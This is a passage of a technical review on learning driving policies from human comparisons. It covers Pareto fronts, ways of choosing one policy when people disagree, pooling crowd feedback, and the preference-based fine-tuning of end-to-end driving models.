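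Consistency is still worth having, because some popular methods lack it. The proof that qEHVI can fail uses an example with one objective and four settings. Setting 1 is known to be bad, with a score of −1, and setting 2 scores 0. Settings 3 and 4 are either both better than setting 2 or both worse. Suppose the program starts with a 0.7 probability that both are worse, which would make setting 2 the best. qEHVI then selects settings 3 and 4 for comparison every time. The person's answers show which of the two is better, but not whether either beats setting 2, so the probability never changes from 0.7. In the experiments, qEHVI was the worst method overall, and on one test problem even random choice clearly beat it.

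### The units of an objective that nobody measures

qEHVI fails because comparisons reveal only differences in scores, as the proof of consistency shows. If the program keeps comparing setting $x$ with the reference on one objective, the share of comparisons that $x$ wins approaches the probability given by the logistic rule. That probability depends only on $(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))/\lambda$, where $f$ is the latent score and $\lambda$ is the noise in the answers, so even unlimited answers reveal only the difference in scores divided by the noise. Adding 5 to every score does not change the probability, and neither does doubling both the scores and the noise. The same is true of the cumulative normal version of the rule, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses.

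Each axis of the front is measured in units of the viewer's noise. Suppose one viewer picks clip A over clip B on collision avoidance 88% of the time. Under the logistic rule, A is ahead by 2 units. If a second viewer's answers are half as noisy, that viewer picks A 98% of the time, and A is ahead by 4 units. The gap doubles even though both viewers saw the same clips, with the same distances between the cars.

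This matters most for the collision-avoidance axis, because readers could mistake it for a measure of risk. A policy that is 2 units better might leave half a metre more space or crash half as often, and the answers are consistent with both. The driving test also has no crash rate to estimate, since the white car does the same thing every time and each policy either hits it or doesn't.

Severe outcomes are especially hard to place on such an axis. If one clip shows a crash and the other a wide miss, practically everybody will prefer the miss, whether the two differ by 10 units or 1,000. The estimated gap between the two policies then depends largely on the model's prior assumptions. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) also notes that, without direct measurements, uncertainty about the score stays high even at settings the person has already judged.

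Stretching or shifting an axis never moves a policy on or off the Pareto front, because whether one policy is at least as good as another on every objective depends only on the order of their scores. Stretching an axis does change the apparent exchange rate between objectives. Each objective has its own units, so gaining 3 units of speed tracking for the loss of 1 unit of collision avoidance is not necessarily a good trade. Working out what that trade means in crashes requires other data.

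The missing zero point also affects the search. Subtracting 1 from each of the three lane scores in the example gives P, Q and R lane scores of −0.1, −0.4 and −0.7. The differences are unchanged, and so is every answer a person would give. But the lane score is now negative while the other two are positive, so it is the weakest score for every policy whenever its weight is above zero. The Chebyshev formula then reduces to a weighted sum, and Q can never win. Astudillo and colleagues say that with a small enough $\rho$, every policy on the front wins under some weights. This holds in general only if the scores are measured from a suitable point, such as one below all the plausible values on each objective. The answers don't determine such a point, but a program can easily choose one from its own estimates.

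### Measuring instead of asking

The simulator tracks the car's position, speed and heading at every step, so it can calculate most of what the driving test covered, including exact lane and speed errors, without human input. Astudillo and colleagues used these quantities to stand in for people's subjective impressions.

Gharib and colleagues built their front entirely from measurements. They tuned seven weights in a controller's cost formula by simulating laps of an urban-style road loop, and calculated the mean squared jerk, speed error and lane error for each lap. They tried two ways of finding the front. One combined the three measurements in a weighted sum and ran a separate 300-lap search for each of 66 weightings. The other searched for the front directly, choosing each new setting of the seven controller weights by how much it was expected to extend or fill in the front found so far.

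| | Weighted sums | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated laps | 19,800 | 2,500 |
| Computing time | 7.5 days | 9.0 days |
| Hypervolume | 0.852 | 0.848 |

The direct search needed about an eighth of the laps to get nearly the same result, but it took longer overall because its models slow down as data accumulate. The weighted sums did well even though they can't target points in dents in the front. Perhaps this front has no deep dents, or perhaps some of the 19,800 laps happened to land in them during the search.

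The setting an expert had already tuned by hand was almost on the front, but the search also found one with a much smaller lane error and a slightly larger speed error. Both errors are physical quantities, so an engineer can judge whether the trade is worthwhile. However, the front covers only what the simulator can calculate. Gharib and colleagues divide comfort into physical and psychological parts, and leave out the psychological part because their simulation doesn't reproduce it.

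A developer can combine the two approaches, because the method of Astudillo and colleagues accepts a measured objective in place of one inferred from comparisons. In their test on a walking exoskeleton, the program measured energy use directly and used comparisons only for comfort. If a developer measured lane keeping, speed and heading and asked only how safe each drive looked, the number of questions would fall from 440 to 110.

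*User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) instead has the program measure every objective and uses the person's comparisons to learn how they value the measurements together. The search can then concentrate on the part of the front that the person likes. This becomes more attractive as objectives are added, because fronts tend to grow. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) argues that with four or more objectives, the search should look for the policies the decision-maker wants most rather than the entire front. The driving test had four objectives, so this argument would apply to it. But someone who doesn't yet know what they want, or a group that disagrees, may need to see the alternatives before choosing one.

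### One policy with adjustable weights

The searches described so far produce a list of separate settings. Another approach is to train a single neural network that takes the weights as an extra input, so a passenger can change the driving style during a trip without the network being retrained.

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained such a policy in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. The network receives camera images with each pixel labeled by type of object, the car's speed, the speed limit, the next point on the route, and a weight for each of four styles (aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency). It learns by trial and error to collect reward, and each training drive uses a new random set of weights. The researchers wrote the reward formulas for the four styles,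 so the training uses no comparisons. A fifth reward covers progress, collisions and staying on the road, and the passenger's weights don't affect it.

The weights changed how the car drove. On a right turn at a T-junction, the car reached a lateral acceleration of 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness, and 0.9 m/s² with all of it on comfort. It peaked at about 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed, and averaged around 2 m/s with all of it on comfort. Over 480 further drives, increasing the speed weight raised the average speed, and increasing the comfort weight reduced jerk.

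The driving was poor, even though the policy didn't have to obey traffic lights. The best version completed 57% of its route on average, and its driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other infractions, was 42%. Both figures are averages over 540 sets of weights, so they don't show whether the aggressive settings crashed more often than the comfortable ones.

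A policy can also fail to follow the weights it is given, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that the standard measures can miss this completely. For three video games, they trained some policies that took weights as an input and some that ignored them. In two of the games, a policy that ignored the weights had the highest hypervolume. They propose a direct check, the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the score the policy achieves on it. In the game Snake, this was 0.96 for one objective and −0.66 for another, so raising the second weight tended to lower the policy's score on that objective. A developer of a driving policy should therefore test each weight separately.

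In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a policy for a simulated truck on a three-lane highway and expressed every objective in money. The safety objective is the revenue for finishing the trip minus the cost of any collision, so the method requires putting a price on a collision. The other two objectives are the driver's pay and the energy bill. Weighting all three equally means maximising profit. For a truck alone on the road at a constant speed, they calculated that the cheapest speed was 24 m/s, at €3.68 for 3 km, and the best learned policies matched that cost per metre.

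Crashes can also distort a trade-off. A truck that crashes early uses little energy and little of the driver's time, so its running costs look low. Pathare and colleagues therefore excluded from their front any policy that collided in its test drives. But they tested each policy on only five drives, and a policy that crashes on 10% of drives has a 59% chance of completing five without a crash. A separate rule blocked lane changes when the gaps were too small, and when they removed it, fewer collision-free policies remained on the front.

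Both driving projects combine their objectives in a weighted sum, as most weight-conditioned policies do, so a passenger could try every possible weighting and never get policy Q.

Comparisons can also train this kind of policy. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a teacher two stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and ask which stretch is better under those weights. The program learns a separate reward for each objective from the answers, then trains a policy that accepts any weights. In a highway driving task, this policy outperformed one trained on the true reward. But few people could say which of two drives is better if speed counts for 0.3 and safety for 0.7, and comparisons were meant to spare them from thinking in weights. Asking about one objective at a time, as Astudillo and colleagues do, corresponds to giving that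 objective all the weight and is much easier to understand.

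## How is one policy chosen when criteria or people disagree?

A single passenger can pick a policy from the Pareto front, but a company that puts one policy in thousands of cars has to choose for people who disagree with each other and who may themselves be torn between comfort, speed and safety. Bhatia and colleagues propose a way to make this choice without giving each criterion a weight.

### When no policy beats all the others

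A developer might ask people a single question, such as which of two policies they prefer overall. The developer puts the answers for every pair in a preference matrix, a table showing the share of people who preferred each policy to each of the others. If one policy beats all the rest, the choice is easy. But majority preferences can be circular. For example, 60% of people might prefer policy X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z, and 60% prefer Z to X. Then whichever policy the developer picks, most people would rather have one of the others.

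A random mixture avoids this. If the car uses X, Y and Z with equal probability, its win rate against X is the average of 50% (X against itself), 40% (Y) and 60% (Z), or 50%, a tie. By symmetry, it also ties with Y and Z. A mixture that beats or ties with every policy is called a von Neumann winner, and the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that at least one exists. If a single policy beats all the others, that policy is the von Neumann winner.

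The calculation assumes linearity, meaning that a mixture's share of the votes is the average of the shares of the policies in it. Bhatia and colleagues give an invented example in which this fails. One policy is built for comfort and another for speed, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. Under linearity, a half-and-half mixture would get 45% of the votes against the comfort policy and 55% against the speed policy, so it couldn't beat both. But in the example, a majority prefers the mixture to each original policy, because the comfort policy is very slow, the speed policy is very uncomfortable, and the mixture is acceptable on both counts. Separate votes on comfort and speed can reveal this, but overall votes between the two original policies can't.

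If the car drew one policy at the start of each trip, and people compared single trips, linearity would follow from simple arithmetic. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, however, the car draws again during the drive. Viewers therefore see a drive that follows one policy for part of the way and another for the rest, and they may like it more or less than the average of its parts.

### Target sets and the Blackwell winner

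The developer specifies a target set of all acceptable score combinations instead of weights. A score is the share of people who prefer the policy to a given rival on one criterion. In the comfort-and-speed example, one target set requires scores of at least 40% on both criteria.

The Blackwell winner is the mixture that comes closest to the target set when it faces its worst rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\rho\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big).$$

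Here $P(\pi,\pi')$ is the list of scores that mixture $\pi$ gets against rival $\pi'$, $S$ is the target set of acceptable score combinations, and $\rho$ is the distance from the scores to the nearest combination in $S$. The name comes from David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs at once.

Suppose 80% of people find the comfort policy more comfortable and 80% find the speed policy faster. Each policy then scores only 20% against the other on its weak criterion, which is 20 points below the minimum. In its worst case, a half-and-half mixture scores the average of 50% and 20%, which is 35%, only 5 points below the minimum. No other mixture of the two comes closer, so the half-and-half mixture is the Blackwell winner. This calculation still assumes linearity, but only within each criterion.

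Bhatia and colleagues prove that a target set can reproduce the result of any weighted sum, and that some target sets have winners that no weighted sum would single out. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the number of criteria and the square of the number of policies, so ten policies need about four times as many answers as five.

### The driving study

The researchers tested this with five policies in a simulator that shows the road from above. The policies drove in three worlds: an empty road for 20 time steps, a road with cones for 80, and a road with other cars for 80. Fifty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, compared all ten pairs of policies. For each pair, they said which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. They also said which they would choose to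 take them to their destination.

Policy C, which the researchers had programmed to be conservative, beat each of the others on the overall question, with 57% to 75% of the votes. That made it the von Neumann winner. The researchers also tried nine sets of weights for the five criteria, and C won under all nine. One set came from participants' ratings of how much each criterion mattered, and its weights were almost equal, from 0.18 to 0.22.

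Before collecting any data, the researchers had fixed two target sets:

| Minimum score against any rival | Set S1 | Set S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| More predictable | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Quicker | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| More conservative | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Lower collision risk | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Less aggressive plus lower collision risk | none | 0.90 |

C fails both sets because only 11% of people thought it was quicker than policy B, which drives as fast as it can. As with the Chebyshev formula, C's other strengths can't make up for this.

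The Blackwell winners were a mixture called R1 for the first set and one called R2 for the second. In the second phase, 41 people compared both mixtures with the original five policies:

| Policy | What it does | Share in R1 | Preferred R1 to it | Share in R2 | Preferred R2 to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps right, drives slowly | 9% | 66% | 1% | 66% |
| B | Keeps left, drives as fast as possible | 15% | 76% | 1% | 73% |
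| C | Drives conservatively | 30% | 29% | 31% | 66% |
| D | Heads towards cars and obstacles | 15% | 59% | 2% | 56% |
| E | Keeps to the centre lane, overtakes when it can | 31% | 39% | 65% | 51% |

R2 beat C, the overall favourite, with 27 of 41 votes (66%, one-sided p = 0.0298), but 71% of people preferred C to R1.

The published matrices help explain the difference. Policy E meets every minimum in S1 by itself, and so do many mixtures, including R1. All of them are at distance zero from the set, so the rule ranks them equally. R1 happens to give 39% of its driving to A, B and D, the three policies people liked least.

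S2 is much harder to satisfy. E narrowly fails it because its scores for aggressiveness and collision risk against C add up to 0.86, short of the required 0.90. Mixing in some of C raises that sum but lowers the speed score against B. In a mixture of only C and E, C's share must be between about 29% and 33% to satisfy both requirements, and in R2 it is 31%.

### How strong is the result?

The researchers tested two mixtures and hypothesized that at least one would beat C. If people had no real preference, at least one of two independent tests would reach p = 0.0298 or lower about 6% of the time, so the reported p-value overstates the evidence.

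R2 also only tied with E, its main component. In the first phase, 61% of people had preferred C to E. Perhaps adding some of C to E makes a drive that people like much better than C but no better than E. Or the people in the second phase may have just liked E's style more. The researchers recruited in the United States and started at the same time of day on the same weekday in both phases, but they couldn't ensure that the same people took part. A second vote between C and E would have helped settle the question, but the published results don't include one.

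If the overall votes had been linear, R2 would have got 42% against C and R1 40%. They got 66% and 29%. Unless the change of participants explains both gaps, mixing policies within a drive can make the drive worse as well as better.

Small errors in the matrices can change the winner completely. With 50 people, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and E missed the 0.90 requirement by only 4 points. A few different answers could have made E acceptable on its own. However, Bhatia and colleagues prove that, with the distance measure they used, the chosen mixture's worst-case distance from the target set exceeds the best possible one by at most twice the largest error in the matrices.

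The choice of target set matters even more. Both sets look reasonable, but one led to a mixture that beat C and the other led to one that lost badly. The researchers fixed both sets in advance, so they couldn't tailor them to the answers. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether a program could choose a good set automatically. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Baum's argument that any rule for combining people's preferences is a moral choice by the designer. A target set is such a rule. By requiring 40% on collision risk but only 20% on speed, the researchers made a judgment about how people should drive.

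The winning mixture would also be awkward on a real road because it can change policies mid-drive. R2 draws a policy at random every 18 time steps, so an 80-step drive has five draws. Each new draw changes the policy 48% of the time. A drive of this length typically has about two changes, and 88% of such drives have at least one. A car could be following C's cautious plan behind a lorry when the next draw switches it to a policy that overtakes.

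Viewers didn't seem to mind, and 61% rated R2 more predictable than C. But they were watching recordings from above, in which the random draws had already happened. A cyclist next to the car needs to know what it will do next, and that may depend on a draw that hasn't happened yet. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, the British government proposes that self-driving vehicles should behave in a way that other road users understand. It might be better to treat R2's win as a hint that people want something between C and E. The developer could then build one fixed policy of that kind and test it against both.

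### Pooling answers from people who disagree

A preference matrix doesn't show who disagrees with whom, so a 60–40 split looks the same whether everyone is slightly unsure or two camps want opposite things. Reward learning has the same problem when a developer fits one reward function to everyone's pooled answers. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) works out what such a pooled model learns.

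They assume that each person's reward has two parts. One is the person's own taste, such as a liking for speed. The other is a penalty of $K$ for every unsafe step, which is the same for everybody. Their first theorem says that the pooled model will rank every safe drive above every unsafe one if

$$K > 2L\,r_{\max},$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a drive and $r_{\max}$ is the most that anybody's taste can add or subtract in one step. The reasoning is simple. Over a whole drive, taste can favour one drive over another by at most $2L\,r_{\max}$, so if the penalty is larger than that, one unsafe step outweighs everything else. Everybody then prefers the safe drive, and the model learns what everybody agrees on. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and answers that follow the logistic rule.

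If taste is worth at most one point per step and a drive lasts 64 steps, the penalty $K$ has to exceed 128. Lin and Brown used a penalty of 10 in their experiments, with clips of 16 or 64 steps, because larger penalties made training harder. Their learned rewards still scored safe behaviour above unsafe in the two tasks where they checked, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Real people may not share the penalty. The participant in Bıyık's study who preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road clearly had a different idea of what is unsafe.

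The second theorem is about differences in taste. With unlimited data, a pooled model ranks drives by their Borda count, which is the number of other drives each one beats, averaged over all the answers. Suppose 60% of the answers about three safe drives come from people who rank them fast, medium, slow, and the other 40% come from people with the opposite ranking. The fast drive beats an average of 1.2 others, the medium one 1.0 and the slow one 0.8. The pooled ranking is therefore the same as the larger camp's, and the other camp's answers have no effect on the order. An unsafe drive that everybody ranked last would also come last in the pooled ranking.

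A group's influence depends on its share of the answers, which can be very different from its share of the people. Ten people who prefer fast driving and answer 150 questions each will outweigh 20 cautious people who answer 50 each.

Lin and Brown prove that the pooled ranking matches one group's ranking exactly if the group's share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{n-1}{n+m},$$

where $n$ is the number of drives. To find $m$, take each pair of drives whose order people dispute, count the drives that the group ranks between them, and use the smallest count. In practice $m$ is zero whenever there is any disagreement, because a person who reverses part of the group's ranking must reverse at least one pair of neighbours in it. The threshold is therefore 90% for 10 drives and 99% for 100. That sounds reassuringly high, but a group can take over with much less. Lin and Brown also give a tighter bound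 for rankings without ties, and for two camps with exactly opposite rankings it is just 50%.

The researchers wanted to reuse the shared safety standard in new tasks whose own reward ignores safety. Their method learns a separate style of behaviour for each kind of taste in the data, and a second policy then chooses among these styles to do the new task. Since every style avoids what everybody considers unsafe, the combination should too. Adding the pooled reward to the new task's reward instead would also bring in the majority's tastes.

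With balanced data, this method cut safety violations to 2–3% of the level for a policy optimized for the task reward alone, and it achieved 92–93% of the task performance of a method given the true safety penalty. When one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, these results changed by at most two percentage points. Adding the rewards together was more sensitive to this imbalance. Averaged over different weights, its task performance fell from 107% to 93% of the same benchmark, and its violations rose from 35% to 45%.

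These experiments tested safe control in six simulated environments, none of which involved driving. In some, a ball had to avoid hazards or walls. In others, a simulated ant, swimmer or cheetah had to stay below a speed limit. Formulas generated all the preferences. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of them, task performance held up but safety got worse, which is a concern for a method meant to learn safety from people.

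They also discuss what happens if people agree about what is risky but differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose three people would tolerate zero, one and three close passes per trip. The three agree only that four is too many, so the shared standard is the most tolerant person's. Switching between policies can break even that standard. Suppose the limit is one risk per drive, and one policy takes its only risk early while another takes it late. Each policy stays within the limit, but a car that switches from the first to the second can take both risks. The same could happen with R2.

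### Whose preferences count?

All these methods count only the preferences of the people who answer, so they leave out others who bear some of the risk, such as a cyclist whom the car overtakes. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, asked people to imagine themselves as passengers when answering the overall question.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a case like this to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A passenger has to get to an important meeting, and the car comes up behind a cyclist going half its speed. Staying behind the cyclist would delay the passenger. The oncoming lane is empty, but crossing the solid double lines into it is illegal. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues also asked how a car should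 handle conflicts between the intentions of the people involved, but left those answers for later work.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, when people's feedback differs. But the theory needs a list of voters before it can be applied, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), citing Baum, points out that it seems unable to settle who should have a vote.

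A developer could at least ask people to judge from different positions. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) surveyed people about a slow cart moving among pedestrians and asked them to answer either as passengers or as pedestrians. Participants mostly wanted the cart to keep its path separate from pedestrians' and to follow their flow without disturbing them. Even those answering as passengers tended to think the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way.

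This suggests that passengers care about others, at least at low speed, when they lose little by giving way. The evidence from crash dilemmas is mixed. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they were less confident that manufacturers would program cars this way. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which people favoured cars that protect their occupants regardless of the consequences. A developer who asks only passengers can't assume that their answers will reflect everyone else's interests.

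Another option is to let the public set the limits. Shergold and Parkhurst, at the University of the West of England, say the debate is largely confined to experts, with very little public dialogue about how pedestrians, cyclists and drivers will share the road with automated vehicles. A British consultation on draft safety principles was open to anyone, with no technical knowledge required, until 9 September 2026 (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). Under one draft principle, self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Under another, they should take particular care around those most at risk, including cyclists, children and disabled people. The final version is due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British insurance brokers' trade body, BIBA (2026).

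The government also commissioned six workshops with members of the public, which Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues wrote up. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that this kind of research gives people time to learn, hear other views and discuss trade-offs before they make up their minds. Someone comparing clips online has none of that. But workshops produce principles such as being considerate around cyclists, and a developer still has to turn these into numbers, such as how much room to leave when overtaking.

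Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, offer a more formal way to find all the options that society can accept, leaving the final choice among them for later. Voters rank the options and also say which ones they approve of. The researchers argue that an option should fail if too few people approve of it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. They mention the behaviour of autonomous vehicles as a possible use. Road users in general could decide which driving policies are acceptable, and passengers could then pick a favourite from that list.

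A voting rule can protect minorities by giving each group a veto that depends on its size. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than a share $1-s$ of the options to it. Suppose 100 people vote on ten overtaking policies, and 25 are cyclists who all prefer wider gaps. The cyclists can block the two policies that pass closest to them, even if all 75 other voters approve of both.

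If only five of the 100 voters are cyclists, they can't block any of the ten policies. A group's veto power grows with its size, not with the risk its members face, and cyclists may be the ones who get hurt even when they are few. A developer could give them extra votes to compensate, but would then have to decide how many.

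## What replaces human comparisons in today's end-to-end driving models?

An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that takes in camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and outputs the path the car should follow for the next few seconds. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 140 million parameters that runs on production cars in three Chinese cities. A network that large needs far more comparisons than a small controller, so developers now get most of them from sources other than people answering queries.

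Training starts with imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce the path a human driver took in recorded scenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls any later refinement of the network post-training. It points out that two paths can be equally far from the human's, on average, even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason. Imitation also penalises errors in opposite directions equally. If the human made an emergency stop, a plan that stops two metres before the human's stopping point is penalised as much as one that stops two metres past it, but only the second might hit the car in front. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a model needs to learn which mistakes matter.

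### How preference pairs change the model

The usual tool is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each training example is a scene with a preferred path $y_w$ and a rejected path $y_l$. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the network gives to path $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before fine-tuning. Each fraction is the factor by which fine-tuning has changed a path's probability. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model, with $\beta$ times the log of the fraction used as the value of a drive. The loss is small when the changes in probability agree with the label.

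Suppose the frozen copy gives each path a probability of 0.10. At the start of training, the network gives the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the preferred path to 0.20 and lowers the rejected one to 0.05, which increases the bracket to 1.39. If $\beta$ is 1, the loss drops to 0.22, leaving little to gain from further training. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Shang and colleagues use, the loss is still 0.63, so training keeps widening the gap between the two probabilities. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the network move far from the frozen copy.

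The loss depends only on the difference between the two logs, so training can make the preferred path less likely. If the preferred path falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the rejected one falls to 0.0125, the bracket is again 1.39. The network is now half as likely to take the path it was supposed to learn, and the lost probability has gone to paths that nobody compared. Shang and colleagues guard against this drift by keeping their earlier training loss running alongside DPO.

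### Labels from human raters and from a vision-language model

The robotaxi company Waymo has published a dataset in which expert raters scored three possible paths per scene on a scale from 0 to 10. The three paths in each scene form three pairs, so the roughly 2,000 training scenes provide about 6,000 human comparisons.

The Rater Feedback Score tests a model against the same ratings. It gives the model's path the score of the closest rated path. This is fairer than measuring the distance to a single human drive, because more than one path can be good. But Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, object that the ratings are expensive to collect, and that without a public scoring guide nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8. The score is also coarse, because once a plan is inside the "trust region" around a rated path, getting any closer may not change its score. And a sensible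 plan that resembles none of the three rated paths can be scored only by its distance from them.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), all but one of whom work at Waymo, used this dataset in *VL-DPO* to test whether a machine could make the comparisons. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. For each scene, the driving model generated 12 paths. Gemini received camera images from the last few seconds and a top-down drawing of each path, answered a series of questions about the road and its hazards, and then picked a path. Pairing its choice with each of the others gave 11 comparisons per scene. Gemini is used only to prepare the training data and does not run in the car.

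The results, from May 2026, cover 479 scenes. The last column is the average distance from the raters' favourite path over five seconds.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.29 | 3.20 |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitating the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

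Most of the improvement still came from people, since imitating the path that the raters liked best accounts for 0.55 of the total gain of 0.87. Training on Gemini's pairs alone gained 0.15 and moved the paths further from the raters' favourite, as one would expect from a loss that doesn't constrain where the lost probability goes.

Gemini's pairs led to a higher main score than the human pairs, although the human pairs produced closer paths. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's comparisons are more varied and informative. However, Gemini's set had 11 pairs per scene against three in the human set, and its pairs compared the driving model's own paths, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than a person. When Xu and colleagues scored Gemini's choices directly, the average was 7.30, barely above the 7.23 for the path to which the driving model already assigned the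 highest probability.

### Labels from drivers who take over

Cars on the road produce a different kind of label whenever the driver takes over. Ren and colleagues collected 11,162 such takeovers, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after. Most involved navigation, lane changes or obstacle avoidance.

A takeover shows that the driver objected to the car's plan, but the driver's response is a poor example to copy. Drivers sometimes intervene when the plan was fine and often react late when it was bad, so a model that imitates them will learn to react late too. A takeover also doesn't provide a proper pair for comparison, because the car never finished the interrupted plan and nobody knows how it would have turned out.

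Ren and colleagues therefore train a separate scorer instead of fine-tuning the driving model on pairs. The scorer learns to give a lower score to any six-second stretch of driving that contains a takeover. It then ranks alternatives to the recorded path, including the driver's correction moved forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. If an alternative scores clearly higher than the recorded path, the driving model learns to imitate it instead. This happened for about a third of the paths just before a takeover.

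They tested the result in November 2026 on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real logs, where the car's actions change what its cameras see but the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The original model got through 70.9% of the scenes without a collision or other failure. Direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.3%, and the new method raised it to 81.6%. In scenes where another car cut in, direct imitation did slightly worse than the original model (84.9% against 86.9%), perhaps because it reacted late and a cut-in leaves little time.

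In TakeAD, a related project by Ren and colleagues, an expert program takes over in a simulator instead of a human driver. These takeovers are cheaper and can be made into pairs, but they don't reflect any person's objections.

### Labels from a formula

The cheapest judge is a formula. Most of this work uses NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. In each scene the model plans four seconds ahead, and a simulator works out how the car would follow the plan while everyone else on the road does what they did in the recording. The original version scores the result with the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

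$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC checks that the car is never about to hit anything, and C measures comfort. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

Shang and colleagues had the simulator score 8,192 standard paths in every training scene. They first trained the network to give each path a probability proportional to $\text{Sim}^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}$, where Sim measures its similarity to the human's path. The small exponent weakens the influence of similarity. A path must be about 7 m further from the human's, combined over eight points, for its target probability to halve.

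For the DPO stage, Shang and colleagues sample many paths and prefer the one with the highest target probability. They reject the path that most resembles the human's among those with a PDMS below 30. Rejecting the path with the lowest target probability would make an easy pair, and a network learns little from easy pairs, as does a program learning someone's weights. On NAVSIM's test scenes in September 2025, training on easy pairs raised the average score from 88.8 to 89.3, while training on the harder pairs raised it to 90.0.

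Shang and colleagues also trained the network on the formula alone, leaving out similarity to human driving. The progress score rose from 84.0 to 85.9, but the collision score fell from 97.9 to 95.3 and the time-to-collision score from 93.6 to 88.7. They describe the resulting behaviour as aggressive and unreasonable. So even this method relies on human driving to limit the behaviour that the formula alone produces.

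In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a pair of candidate paths wastes the other candidates. They take the quarter of the candidates closest to the human's path and sort them by score into desirable, undesirable and in between, so that each can contribute to training without being paired.

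### When the car outscores the driver

Scores have risen quickly since then. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 94.1 in August with a model that looks up its past failures in similar scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) now has the highest published score, 95.6, which it reached in November. Its method bends the human's path in thousands of ways, scores every version in the simulator, and uses the best ones as extra examples to imitate.

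The human drivers in the recordings average 94.8, so by this measure the best model drives better than people do. The sub-scores tell a different story:

| | Human drivers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| On the drivable area | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Time to collision | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 93.4 |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 95.6 |

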